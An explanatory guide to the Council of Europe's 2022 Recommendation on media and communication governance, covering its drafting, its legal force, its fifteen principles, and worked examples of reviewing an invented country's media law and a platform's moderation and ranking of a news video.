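# The Council of Europe's 2022 Recommendation on media and communication governance, CM/Rec(2022)11

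## What the Recommendation is and how it was made

Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)11 on principles for media and communication governance is a non-binding text that the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted on 6 April 2022. Its fifteen principles concern how states, media companies and online platforms make and enforce the rules of public communication. The topics range from press subsidies and ownership limits to content moderation and the ranking of posts in a feed. An accompanying explanatory memorandum breaks the principles down into guidance for different public and private actors, according to the Council of Europe's news item *European principles for media and communication governance ascertained* (2022).

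The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union. Its founding treaty, the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), now lists 46 members: all 27 EU states and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022, three weeks before the Recommendation was adopted, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2022) on its media committee's June 2022 session.

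The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation CM/Rec (202x)xx of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2021), dated 7 July, gives the reasons for a new text. Users and advertising had moved to platforms, leaving most private news outlets in crisis. Media had come to depend on platforms to reach their audiences, and platforms were selecting and ranking what people saw, which the preamble calls an "active curatorial or editorial role". According to the preamble, the aims of media policy had not changed, but rules that covered only the media could no longer achieve them.

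### Legal force

Each member state has one seat and one vote on the Committee of Ministers. The seats belong to the foreign ministers, but their deputies, usually the ambassadors in Strasbourg, do most of the work. Article 15.b of the Statute lets the Committee address recommendations to governments and ask what they have done about them. The Council of Europe states in *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* that recommendations do not bind member states, so a government that ignores one faces at most a question from the Committee.

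In *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*, Polakiewicz described the practice for recommendations in his capacity as the organisation's Legal Adviser. Drafters write "should" where a treaty would have "shall". A recommendation takes effect for all members at once, since no parliament has to ratify it. The Statute requires a unanimous vote, but under a gentleman's agreement of November 1994 no delegation insists on unanimity once two-thirds of the votes are in favour (31 votes, if all 46 states take part). A government that cannot or will not apply some passage may record a "reservation". Strictly speaking, no state needs a reservation to a non-binding text, and Polakiewicz takes the habit as a sign that states treat recommendations as norms. This is a reasonable inference, but by his own account few states record reservations, and the lack of one may equally mean that a government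 has no plans to act.

Legislators and administrators also consult recommendations when they draft rules. At least once, states have turned one into binding law, when they committed themselves in the convention implementing the Schengen Agreement to the data protection standard of a 1987 recommendation on police files. Courts cite recommendations too. In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), a case about a news portal's liability for its readers' comments, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights set out passages from the 2011 recommendation on a new notion of media, from which the 2022 text takes its definition of media. Such a citation can strengthen an argument about the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not give anyone a right to sue on the recommendation itself.

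The explanatory memorandum has a lower standing than the Recommendation. The Council of Europe's Secretariat is responsible for such memoranda, which are meant to make the adopted texts easier to understand. Much of the concrete guidance on the fifteen principles is in the memorandum, so anyone who accuses a government of falling short should check whether the guidance they cite comes from the memorandum or the Recommendation itself.

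### Article 10 and its test for restrictions

Unlike the Recommendation, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state. It protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Its second paragraph allows restrictions only if they are prescribed by law, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society.

If a statute fined platforms for leaving "false news" online for more than a day, the Court would first ask whether the law was accessible and precise enough for a platform or a user to foresee its consequences. A statute that left "false news" undefined could well fail this test, which would end the case. The Court would next ask whether the statute pursued an aim on the closed list in Article 10: national security, territorial integrity, public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, health or morals,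 the reputation or rights of others, the confidentiality of information, or the authority and impartiality of the courts. Governments rarely lose at this stage. Most cases are decided on necessity. The state must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure in proportion to the aim. A one-day deadline with heavy fines would give platforms a reason to delete lawful posts to be safe, and the Court would count that against the statute. States have some latitude in judging necessity (the "margin of appreciation"), but little where political speech is at stake.

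The test matters for the whole Recommendation because regulation that serves its principles can itself breach Article 10. In the memorandum attached to the Council of Europe's draft, the experts point out that regulatory and other governance instruments interfere with freedom of expression, whatever their purpose, and must meet the Convention's requirements. Article 10 binds states directly, whereas the drafters wrote only that private companies "should protect and respect" freedom of expression and remedy breaches "as appropriate". They added that companies have this responsibility whether or not the state meets its own obligations.

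### The drafting, 2020 to 2022

For 2020 and 2021, the Committee of Ministers instructed its Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI) to prepare guiding principles addressing the shift from established channels to social networks. The mandate arose from concerns about the manipulation of public opinion, a lack of public trust and "information disorder". A new Committee of Experts on Media Environment and Reform (MSI-REF) did the drafting under the CDMSI's supervision. The CDMSI designated seven of the MSI-REF's thirteen members as representatives of member states, and the Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts. Maria Donde of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, chaired the MSI-REF.

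Five members served as rapporteurs for the committee's three texts. They included Mark Cole, a professor of media law at the University of Luxembourg, and Manuel Puppis, who studies media systems at the University of Fribourg. The CDMSI commented on drafts in November 2020 and May 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-REF Committee of Experts on Media Environment and Reform* page, the public had about a month, from 8 July to 10 August 2021, to comment on a text covering the whole of media policy.

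MSI-REF met for the last time on 23 and 24 September 2021, by videoconference, with ten of its thirteen members present. The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2021) mentions only "minor textual changes" to the governance text, including to the passages on the state's role in content moderation and on which actors should take on which governance functions. It names no contributor to the consultation and summarises no comments. The experts' own draft asks governments that hold consultations to explain why they accepted or rejected a submission. The governance text was on the agenda for the second day, when the meeting lacked a quorum, and the members approved it afterwards in writing. The only disagreement in the report concerns a different text, on elections. One member wanted it to specify that oversight authorities are independent every time it mentioned them, and the others thought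 once was enough.

The CDMSI went through the draft section by section at its plenary of 1 to 3 December 2021 and approved it "with some revisions", which the Council of Europe's *20th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2021) does not list. There is no record of a reservation or a divided vote on this text, though members split 30 to 2, with 6 abstentions, over a recommendation on hate speech at the same session. The GR-H, the Committee of Ministers' rapporteur group on human rights, then immediately supported the governance text, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it without debate, as the Council of Europe's report of June 2022 notes. The text may have passed easily because states agreed with it, and perhaps partly because the draft memorandum allows them "considerable flexibility and discretion" in carrying out the principles.

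The Council of Europe adopted the Recommendation on 6 April 2022, the date given in Cole (2022), *Council of Europe publishes recommendations on principles for media and communication governance*. The Council of Europe's own news item on the new principles is dated 12 April.

The Committee of Ministers adopted two companion texts on the same day. MSI-REF had drafted CM/Rec(2022)12, on electoral communication and media coverage of election campaigns. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe sets guidelines for digital political campaigns* describes it as a call for co-regulation, in which states, platforms and civil society work out the rules together. CM/Rec(2022)13, on the impacts of digital technologies on freedom of expression, came from a separate expert committee, MSI-DIG. It covers in more detail the conditions that Article 10 sets for the regulation and self-regulation of platforms. According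 to Cole, it calls for platforms to establish their moderation procedures in advance, for proportionate responses to problematic content, for simple means of redress and for researchers' access to data. It is useful alongside CM/Rec(2022)11 for assessing a platform's moderation, while CM/Rec(2022)12 is more specific on election campaigns.

### Definitions

MSI-REF set out its definitions in the July 2021 draft. Both committees later revised the text, so the adopted version is the one to quote for exact wording.

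**Media and communication governance** covers far more than law. The drafters included statutory regulation, co-regulation (self-regulation by an industry with a state mandate or some state oversight), and industry self-regulation, such as a press council. They also included "private ordering", meaning rules that a single company makes and enforces. A newspaper's editorial guidelines and a platform's terms of service are both private ordering. The drafters also counted informal norms and technological solutions, such as the design of algorithmic systems. Changing a ranking formula is therefore governance, and the principles on transparency and participation apply to it.

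**Media** are services whose providers meet six criteria "or a combination thereof". The criteria come from the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2011)7 of the Committee of Ministers to member states* (2011):

- an intent to act as media;
- the purpose of producing and disseminating content;
- editorial control over that content;
- adherence to professional standards;
- an effort to reach an audience;
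- public expectation that the service will behave as media do.

The drafters set no minimum number of criteria, and they name only the first four when explaining the scope of the text. This leaves room for judgement in borderline cases, such as a one-person newsletter with a large readership and no formal code of ethics. The text covers print, broadcast and online media, as well as audio and video streaming services.

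**Platforms** are digital services that connect participants in multisided markets, set the rules for their interactions, and use algorithmic systems to analyse data and personalise the service. A market is multisided when one service brings together groups that want something from each other, as a search engine does with readers, publishers and advertisers. The drafters' examples are search engines, news aggregators, video-sharing services and social networks. A site where anyone can upload a video is therefore a platform, but a subscription service that chooses its own films counts as media. Broadband networks and person-to-person messaging are classed separately as electronic communications networks and services.

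**Algorithmic systems** are applications that perform tasks such as sorting, classifying or inferring data, selecting and prioritising items, making recommendations or taking decisions. The definition comes from a 2020 recommendation on the human rights impacts of such systems. It does not require machine learning, so a simple rule that puts the newest post first would qualify.

Duties vary between actors within these categories. The drafters wanted a *graduated* approach, in which duties grow with an actor's size, market share and impact, and a *differentiated* one, in which duties depend on the actor's role in producing, spreading or using content. A duty that would be excessive for a small local forum may be justified for a dominant social network.

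### The fifteen principles

The first five principles are procedural and cover how anyone, public or private, should make and enforce rules. The other ten are substantive. Principle 6 applies to every stage of communication, and Principles 7 to 15 cover the production, dissemination and use of content, in that order. The names below follow the official summary, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)11 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022).

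| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Procedural | 1. Transparency and accountability<br>2. Openness and inclusiveness<br>3. Independence and impartiality<br>4. Evidence-based and impact-oriented governance choice<br>5. Agility and flexibility |
| Overarching | 6. Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms in communication |
| Production | 7. Securing media freedom<br>8. Promoting media pluralism and safeguarding the sustainability of journalism<br>9. Ensuring transparency of content production<br>10. Ensuring compliance with content obligations and professional standards |
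| Dissemination | 11. Ensuring functioning markets and protecting personal data<br>12. Responding to the risks of platforms spreading illegal content and legal but harmful content<br>13. Mitigating the risks posed by algorithmic curation, selection and prioritisation |
| Use | 14. Guaranteeing human rights and fundamental freedoms in media and platform use<br>15. Empowering users and fostering responsible use |

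At least one of these names changed after the consultation draft. Principle 12 in the draft concerned "illegal or otherwise harmful content". The official summary replaces "otherwise harmful" with "legal but harmful", which makes it explicit that the principle covers lawful speech. Principle 13 may also have changed. The draft called for the accountability of algorithmic systems, whereas the summary refers to the accountability of the actors who develop and implement them. Holding those actors accountable is more workable because a regulator can question a company.

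### What governments are asked to do

The operative part of the Council of Europe's draft contains five requests to governments. First, they should review their laws, policies and practices against the principles and promote the principles' implementation. Second, in doing so, they should take account of Article 10, the Court's case law and earlier recommendations. Third, they should promote the text at home and abroad, starting with a translation. The drafters had regional and minority languages in mind as well as national ones. Fourth, they should regularly evaluate what they have done. Fifth, they should involve others throughout, notably companies, journalists, self-regulatory bodies, civil society and academics. Cole, who helped write the text, describes the adopted version in much the same terms.

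The drafters did not specify how long the "regular intervals" between national reviews should be. In the draft memorandum, they call the reviews voluntary and suggest that governments could use the results to exchange information within the Committee of Ministers.

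## How to review a country's media rules against the principles

A reviewer can work through Principles 1 to 11 in five steps, although the Recommendation does not set out a procedure for reviewing a country's rules. Most of the detail below comes from the Council of Europe's draft memorandum of July 2021, so a reviewer should check it against the final memorandum before quoting it.

An invented country can serve as a test case. It is outside the EU and has five million people, four million of them adults. Sixty per cent of the adults (2.4 million) use the same foreign-owned video-sharing platform. A local news aggregator, a site that collects links to other outlets' stories, has 20,000 users, nearly all of them in a town with 30,000 adults. The country also has a public broadcaster with television, radio and a streaming app. The government is preparing a new media law.

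### Step 1: Sort the actors

The reviewer first sorts services, rather than companies, into media, platforms and network operators, because one company may run several kinds of service. The broadcaster's channels and app are media, and the video service is a platform. The aggregator is a platform if software personalises its links. If an editor picks them by hand, it looks more like a media outlet and would need to give readers a masthead and published editorial standards. Network operators, such as the cable company that carries the broadcaster's channels, fall mainly under Principle 11.

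Some duties also apply to "other actors producing content for economic or political gain" once they reach a certain size, market share or impact. A party-funded video channel could be one of these actors, and a reviewer who looks only at the three main categories would miss it.

The next thing to review is scale. In the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2011)7* (2011), the phrase "graduated and differentiated" referred to the part a service plays in producing and spreading content. The 2021 drafters separated the two words and used "graduated" only for differences in scale. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) defends graduated media regulation on the ground that scale correlates with impact on society. That is plausible for a whole country but less so for a single town. The aggregator reaches 0.5% of the country's adults and perhaps two-thirds of the town's. The drafters do not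 say which figure to use, although they want ownership rules to take account of local markets.

### Step 2: Establish the problem

Under Principle 4, a government needs evidence of a problem before it regulates. Suppose the government believes the video platform is taking audiences and advertising from local news, and proposes to make the platform show the public broadcaster's news more prominently. The government would first need to know how many people get local news through the platform, where the advertising money went and which newsrooms have shrunk. The platform holds much of this data. Under Principle 11, regulators should therefore have the power to demand reports and carry out sector inquiries.

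The government should then carry out a regulatory and a human rights impact assessment, and consult widely on both. The Recommendation distinguishes adequacy, meaning whether a measure would solve the problem proportionately, from effectiveness, meaning how well it would work once in force. The prominence rule might be easy to enforce, but promoting a national broadcaster would do little for a local newspaper and could even push the newspaper's videos further down the feed. The proposal is therefore inadequate for its stated purpose, however effective it might be. Platforms and media should make the same assessments before adopting new rules of their own.

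A residents' association usually cannot pay economists and lawyers to write its submission, as a platform can. The drafters warn that an evidence-based approach should not disadvantage civil society groups for this reason, but they suggest no remedy. A regulator could publish its data in usable form, hold a local hearing and treat what residents say there as evidence. A reviewer can check whose submissions the final assessment cites.

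### Step 3: Choose the form of regulation

A government can choose between statute, co-regulation, industry self-regulation and private ordering. For media content, CM/Rec(2022)11 favours starting with self-regulation, because the state should interfere with Article 10 rights only where strictly necessary. For some structural matters, it favours using statute from the start.

| Matter | Starting point | When the state should step in |
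|---|---|---|
| Ownership disclosure and limits on media concentration | Statute | From the start |
| Protecting minors and other vulnerable groups from harmful media content | Industry self-regulation or private ordering | When the industry cannot make these effective and independent, or when the public interest requires a stronger state role |
| Journalistic and ethical standards | Industry self-regulation | When the industry cannot make it effective and independent |
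| Company rules that interfere with people's rights | Private ordering | When the rules do not protect freedom of expression and other rights |

Where private rules fall short, the Recommendation's usual remedy is co-regulation. The public interest alone does not justify government intervention in journalistic ethics. The government must show that the industry's own system has failed, and even then it must respect editorial independence.

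The Recommendation does not define failure, but it says a working press council needs stable funding and the power to make newspapers publish prominent corrections, critical rulings and apologies. If the invented country's press council can only send letters, the state has grounds to act. It could give the council those powers by law and let the council keep judging complaints. Replacing the council with a ministry department would go much further than the Recommendation was intended to allow.

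According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the case for co-regulation is that it draws on the expertise of people inside the regulated companies while an outside body checks the process. Its weakness is that the companies may keep control. *Institutionalising platform dependence* (van Drunen, 2026) criticises the European Media Freedom Act, a binding EU law that protects journalistic content from arbitrary moderation, for leaving critical procedural duties to the platforms. It argues that this may entrench the power the Act was meant to limit, and calls for structural measures instead. The argument draws on existing scholarship and does not measure the Act's effects, but it can help a reviewer recognise a weak co-regulatory scheme, in which the platform writes the rules, holds the data and decides the complaints, and the regulator only receives an annual report.

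### Step 4: Check the process

**Published rules and decisions (Principle 1).** The law should state what regulators and the police may do to media and platforms, and how much discretion they have. Authorities should publish their decisions. People need an out-of-court remedy and access to a judge. Companies should publish their terms in plain language, translate them for the countries where they operate, and tell users about changes in advance. Both authorities and companies should regularly publish anonymised information about individual decisions that restrict content.

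**Real consultation (Principle 2).** Those affected need enough time to respond, and the government should publish the results with its reasons for accepting or rejecting submissions. A reviewer can also compare the bill before and after the consultation to see whether anything changed. Companies should consult too, including on their algorithmic systems. The Recommendation applies the procedural principles in proportion to size, so the video platform might hold hearings in the country, while the aggregator could post a proposed change and invite comments by email.

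**Independent regulators (Principle 3).** In the invented country, a simple majority in parliament appoints all five members of the media regulator. Their terms end with the parliament's, and the culture ministry sets the regulator's budget every year. The statute sets this out clearly, as the Recommendation advises. It still falls short because the Recommendation also calls for rules that shield the regulator from political forces, and warns against partisan appointments and "undue closeness" to industry. Staggered terms, a two-thirds majority for appointments and a multi-year budget would all help, though the Recommendation prescribes none of them. The reviewer should also look at practice: who lost their seat and why, whether the budget fell after an unwelcome decision, and where former members now work.

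Media and platforms can shape the public debate about their own regulation. Principle 3 also calls for their coverage and ranking of that debate to be free of their owners' private interests. A state could hardly enforce this without interfering in editorial decisions, so self-regulation and the disclosure of interests are safer.

Under Principle 5, authorities and companies should both review their rules regularly, with outsiders taking part. A review that relies only on the 2022 text would miss later standards. On 8 April 2026, the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on online safety and the empowerment of users and content creators, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe advocates making users and creators of online content accountable*.

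### Step 5: Check the substance

The verbs in the Recommendation show how much choice a government has on each point. "Should" sets an expectation. "Should consider" means a government may decide against a measure after examining it. "Can", "may" and "might" only give permission.

Under Principle 6, states should apply restrictions narrowly, and the drafters warn against stricter rules for content on platforms than for the same content elsewhere. The new law would fail this principle if it let a minister block a website by letter, because the drafters regard a decision by a court or independent authority as the minimum, together with judicial review and strict limits on scope and duration. Their sentence on this minimum also mentions removals by private companies. Taken literally, it would require a court or independent authority to approve every deletion by a platform, which is hard to reconcile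 with their guidance on moderation. It makes more sense to apply the minimum to state orders.

Under Principle 7, states should guarantee editorial independence and protect journalists from threats, arbitrary searches and the seizure of their equipment. They should also protect confidential sources and give journalists access to official documents. The police may ignore a law that meets these standards on paper, so the reviewer needs case records as well as the statute. The media also have duties, such as weighing a story against the privacy of the people in it.

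Principle 8 makes the most demands about public money and market structure. States should limit how much of the media one owner can control, whether through several newspapers, a newspaper and a television station, or a producer and its distributor. The limits may use audience share, turnover, capital shares or voting rights. States generally should not require permission to publish, though they may license broadcasters, for example where frequencies are scarce. They should fund public service media adequately and predictably, and subsidise private news media. An autonomous body should award the subsidies on criteria that are set in advance and neutral between viewpoints. State advertising should follow the same criteria, so that a government cannot use it to reward friendly newspapers.

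The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)4* (2022), adopted three weeks earlier, gives more detail on funding journalism. It allows targeted support for hard-pressed fields such as local and investigative reporting, and states that this may work better than general measures. Tax advantages should in principle apply equally to print and online outlets. It also advises against diverting public service media funding to other media. If the invented country's government paid for a local news fund out of the broadcaster's budget, it would serve one aim of Principle 8 but undermine another.

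Under Principle 9, media should disclose who owns, manages and funds them, both to the public and to a regulator, which should publish regular overviews of the market. Exceptions are possible where disclosure would endanger freedom of expression, as it might for the backers of an exiled newspaper. States should also require media to be more open about the algorithmic systems they use, including possible bias. For example, a broadcaster that uses software to write up election results should say so. Trade secrecy alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse disclosure.

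Principle 10 covers content standards. States should define illegal content clearly in law and use other means to deal with content that is harmful but legal, such as requiring broadcasters to consider its effect on children. They "might" also require accurate and balanced reporting, mainly from audio and audiovisual media. Remedies should normally come after publication, and injunctions should be exceptional. States should also watch for people who systematically use legal remedies to stop content from being produced.

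Under Principle 11, states should ensure affordable broadband and protect net neutrality, the rule that network operators treat traffic without discrimination. For networks with significant market power, the drafters favour *ex ante* rules, which apply before any abuse has occurred, to guarantee fair access where competition law is not enough. For platforms, they wrote that states "should modernise" competition law to take account of the power that user data brings, and "should consider" *ex ante* rules. Remedies could be structural, such as the forced sale of a business. Cole describes the adopted text more cautiously, writing that ensuring functioning markets "could entail" modernising competition law. This may be only a paraphrase, but a reviewer should check the final wording before faulting a government for keeping its old competition act.

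Under Principle 11, the video platform should also use data fairly. It can see which of the broadcaster's programmes people watch and when they stop, but it should not use this knowledge to gain an advantage over the broadcaster, for example in planning rival programmes. It should also have users' consent before combining their data with data from the company's other services.

The three services in the invented country would have quite different duties:

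| Service | Main duties under Principles 1 to 11 | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video platform | Translate its terms; consult on rule changes and assess their impact; report to the regulator; use data fairly | Whether it faces advance rules, media ownership limits or a duty to promote certain kinds of content |
| Local aggregator | Publish clear terms; give notice of changes; obey data protection law | How far to lighten its other duties; whether its reach in the town counts as impact |
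| Public broadcaster | Publish its editorial standards and funding; separate fact from opinion; disclose its use of algorithms; involve the public in its internal governance | Whether a licence fee, a tax or the state budget pays for it; whether the law requires balanced reporting |

### Missing thresholds

The Recommendation refers to "micro and small actors" and "dominant ones" without giving a number for either. The government could therefore call its law graduated under very different thresholds. It could apply its strictest duties only to platforms that more than 70% of adults use, which would exempt the video platform, or set the threshold at 15,000 users, which would cover the aggregator.

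The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, has a fixed threshold, with its strictest duties applying to platforms with over 45 million EU users, as *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) notes. No platform could reach that number of national users in most Council of Europe states, because their whole populations are smaller. A percentage would work better. Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population, and a tenth of the invented country's would be 500,000 people. The video platform has far more users than that, and the aggregator has far fewer.

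It is therefore reasonable that the Recommendation sets no single threshold, but it could have explained how to choose one. Without such a method, the reviewer has to rely on Principle 4. The government should be able to show why it counted users rather than revenue or viewing time, what evidence supports the threshold, and which services fall just above and below it. If the threshold exempts one company with good political connections, it may also breach Principle 3.

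### Flexibility as an excuse

The drafters say they left states discretion because national media laws are complex and differ widely, the field has changed profoundly within a decade, and many states were already trying new approaches, including self-regulation and co-regulation. They expected different countries to find "functionally equivalent solutions" to the same challenges. That discretion is sensible for 46 states with very different media markets, but it also gives a government an easy defence. The minister in the invented country, for example, might defend the regulator's partisan appointments by saying that the members swear an oath of impartiality and that the Recommendation allows flexibility.

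The reviewer can answer by checking whether the alternative provides the same protection. An oath does not stop a parliamentary majority from choosing loyalists or a ministry from cutting the budget, so it is not equivalent to rules that do. Principle 5 does not support the minister's argument either. Although its name includes the word "flexibility", it is about keeping rules up to date so that they protect freedom of expression effectively. A state with discretion over methods must also still meet the binding minimum set by Article 10.

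A reviewer can use this reasoning to show that a government's defence is poor, but not to make the government change its law. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) says its culture and media committee has voiced "grave concern" about media freedom in Europe and wants a new treaty to protect it. The committee adopted only a draft resolution, and a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

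## What platforms and states must do about moderation and algorithmic ranking

Principles 12 to 15 cover what happens to content once it reaches a platform and what users can do about it. They divide the duties between platforms, which write and apply their own rules, and states, which decide what the law requires of platforms. The Council of Europe's official summary confirms the main duties, but most of the detail again comes from the Council's draft memorandum.

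| Principle | Platforms | States |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Illegal and harmful content | Publish clear rules; use the least restrictive measure; notify users and let them appeal; publish figures | Require the removal of illegal content; require reports to an independent regulator; consider co-regulation |
| 13. Ranking | Assess the effects on human rights; explain data and criteria; give researchers access to data | Require transparency, including about bias; consider independent oversight; require or encourage opt-outs and alternative feeds |
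| 14. Users' rights | Follow due process; protect privacy | Guarantee access to remedies, including courts; oversee companies' compliance |
| 15. Empowering users | Support media literacy; label advertising | Fund and coordinate media literacy for all ages |

Under CM/Rec(2022)11, states "should obligate" platforms to remove illegal content and make their ranking systems more transparent, but are only "encouraged" to consider co-regulation of moderation or independent oversight of ranking.

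### A newspaper's video

Suppose a newspaper in the invented country uploads a three-minute video to the video platform, showing police officers beating a man at a demonstration. The video is legal, but software classifies it as graphic violence, and the platform stops recommending it. Two days later, after 40 users report the video, the platform deletes it.

Under CM/Rec(2022)11, a platform with a rule on violent footage should publish that rule beforehand, in plain language, and explain how it uses software to enforce it. A news editor should be able to find out whether the rule makes an exception for news. Platforms should follow procedures set in advance and treat users without discrimination, both when they remove content and when they rank it lower.

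Any restriction should use the least restrictive technical means and be no broader or longer than strictly necessary. A warning screen or an age limit would probably have protected viewers from the violence in this video. If so, the deletion was excessive, and the demotion may have been too. The Recommendation also warns that software often misses context. A classifier can recognise a beating but miss that the footage is evidence of police misconduct. Human moderators could recognise this, but they need training, support and enough time to watch the video.

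The platform should tell the newspaper what it has done. This is simple if it deleted the video but harder if it demoted it, because every ranking system puts some videos below others. In the draft memorandum, moderation includes "deprioritising" content that breaches a platform's standards. A sensible reading is that the platform should notify the newspaper if it lowered the video for breaking a rule, but not if its software predicted that few people would watch it. In the second case, the newspaper would have to rely on the general explanations of ranking under Principle 13.

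The newspaper should then have an easy and affordable way to appeal. The platform should explain in advance how it handles appeals, and a body independent of the platform should be able to review the decision without a lawsuit. The newspaper should also be able to go to court. The Recommendation sets no deadline for any of these stages, which is a serious gap for news. If the newspaper wins after six weeks, it gets its video back, but the video has lost most of its audience. A national law could fix this by setting a short deadline for content about current events.

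Finally, the platform should publish the number and types of complaints and takedown notices it receives, and the results of its moderation. Separate figures for demotions, deletions and decisions reversed on appeal would be more useful than a total to a regulator checking whether the violence classifier often catches news footage.

Companies' own complaint systems may be faster than a court, but the drafters wrote that states ultimately have the obligation to protect users' human rights and need, at the very least, a mechanism to check that companies comply. For those designing such a mechanism, the CDMSI adopted a separate Council of Europe guidance note, *Content Moderation* (2021), on self-regulation and co-regulation.

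### Extra protection for media

Unlike an ordinary user, the newspaper can also argue that its content is already subject to editorial standards, and sometimes to regulation and independent oversight. For this reason, CM/Rec(2022)11 says platforms should not interfere with media content or override those standards with their own terms of service, and should take organisational and technical measures to prevent this. For example, the video platform could keep a register of recognised outlets and have a trained reviewer check any flagged video of theirs before the software acts. That would probably have prevented both the demotion and the deletion in this case.

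A draft resolution on content moderation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe cites platforms' right to property and freedom of enterprise, which give them a say in what users may post. A platform for children's videos could reasonably refuse some footage on these grounds. The argument is weaker for a service that 60% of adults use and that local newspapers can hardly avoid.

A more serious objection is that special treatment for media can protect disinformation. An outlet can have a newsroom, a large audience and editorial control over its content and still publish falsehoods on a government's behalf. The drafters noted that disinformation "often originates from official sources". The Future of Free Speech's *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* (2023) notes that the EU prohibited the distribution of any content from Russian state-controlled media in 2022. Under a simple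 exemption for media, platforms could not have restricted such outlets until the authorities acted.

The Recommendation protects media content only insofar as it "complies with Council of Europe standards and values", but does not specify who decides whether it complies. If the platform decides, it can withdraw the protection whenever it likes, and if outlets certify themselves, a propaganda channel will do so too. It would be better for an independent body, such as a press council, to keep a register of qualifying outlets and hear challenges to it. The protection should also be procedural, entitling a registered outlet to human review and a chance to respond before its content is removed, but not to immunity from removal. A false report could spread for some hours during the review, though a law could allow faster action where there is an immediate danger to life.

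### Content that is harmful but legal

Everything so far assumes that the video is legal. If it named a child whom a court had ordered the press not to identify, the state should require the platform to remove it. As under Principle 10, states should treat illegal content differently from harmful content that freedom of expression protects. When platforms restrict legal content under their own rules, they should weigh the risk of harm against freedom of expression.

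Critics object that any duty concerning "legal but harmful" content leads platforms to remove too much. *Watching the watchmen* (2021), by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, lists the focus on such content among the shortfalls of platform regulation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Online Safety Regulations Around the World* (2025) advises governments not to require the removal of such content unless they define it precisely enough to meet the standard of legality in human rights law. In November 2022, the British government dropped the duties concerning legal content harmful to adults from its Online Safety Bill. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 concentrates instead on harm to children and on tools that let adults, in the government's words, "take control" of what they see (quoted in a legal analysis on the website of the OSCE, an intergovernmental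 security organisation).

CM/Rec(2022)11 asks states to require removal only of illegal content. That limit does not answer the objection, because the Recommendation also suggests a "duty of care" and an "enhanced standard of responsibility" based on risk. Suppose the invented country fined platforms for failing to reduce "harm to public debate". The platform could not know what would satisfy the regulator. It would lose almost nothing by deleting the newspaper's video but might be fined for keeping it up, so the law would cause the deletion even though the state never ordered it.

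A government can avoid this by limiting duties on legal content to process and user choice, such as risk assessments, warning screens, filters that adults can switch off, and working appeals. A reviewer should object if a law makes a platform liable for leaving a particular legal post online, whatever the law calls the duty.

The Recommendation also proposes measures against disinformation that don't require removing content. States should make public who is behind commercial and political advertising on platforms and who pays for it, and should consider limits on campaign donations and spending. Platforms should label automated accounts and reliable sources. Labelling reliable sources raises the same difficulty as promoting quality journalism in a feed.

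### The risks of ranking and the duties that follow

The drafters considered ranking an even more profound influence on public communication than moderation, because it determines what people find in the first place. They named three risks:

- **Opacity.** Even a system's designers often do not know what information it relies on.
- **Bias.** A system can reproduce discrimination, for example by gender or ethnicity, through its programming or its data.
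- **Commercial or political interest.** Platforms that sell advertising design their systems to hold users' attention, with little regard for the public interest.

There is good evidence that a feed built for engagement can reduce the share of news that users see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on X, compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The data cannot show whether X's owners intended this or it is a side effect of pursuing engagement.

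Under Principle 13, platforms should carry out human rights due diligence when they design, develop and run ranking systems. This means looking for possible harm before a change goes live and checking again afterwards. Ranking criteria should not block access to legal journalism merely because of its form or the political opinion it expresses. For example, before reducing the reach of all violent footage, a video platform could test how many news videos the change would affect.

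Platforms should also tell users which data they process, which criteria they apply and why they selected a particular item. For example, "You watched two videos about this town, and people who watched them also watched this one" gives users the data and one criterion, while "Recommended for you" gives them neither. Platforms should also disclose that commercial or political considerations may influence the ranking. Few would volunteer this, so the Recommendation calls on states to require greater transparency from platforms and media, in proportion to their size, and clear labels on political and commercial influences.

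The wording on access for researchers is weaker, as platforms are only "encouraged" to give researchers and journalists relevant anonymised data. Gauthier and colleagues, working independently of X, had to ask participants to install a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Only 599 of the 4,965 people in the main sample used it at the end of the study. A regulator could get better evidence, because the drafters envisaged platforms reporting to it on how they curate and prioritise content. A useful report would give the share of recommendations going to news before and after each major change.

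### Exposure diversity needs a measure

States should also require or encourage platforms to increase exposure diversity, the variety of sources and views that people actually see. CM/Rec(2022)11 suggests letting users opt out of personalisation and offering alternative feeds that give prominence to quality journalism. It does not specify how to measure diversity, so a platform could claim success after almost any change.

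One possible measure is the effective number of sources. To calculate it, take each outlet's share of a feed, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the total. The following figures are an illustration only and do not come from the Recommendation. A feed of ten items has five from outlet A, three from B and two from C:

1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6

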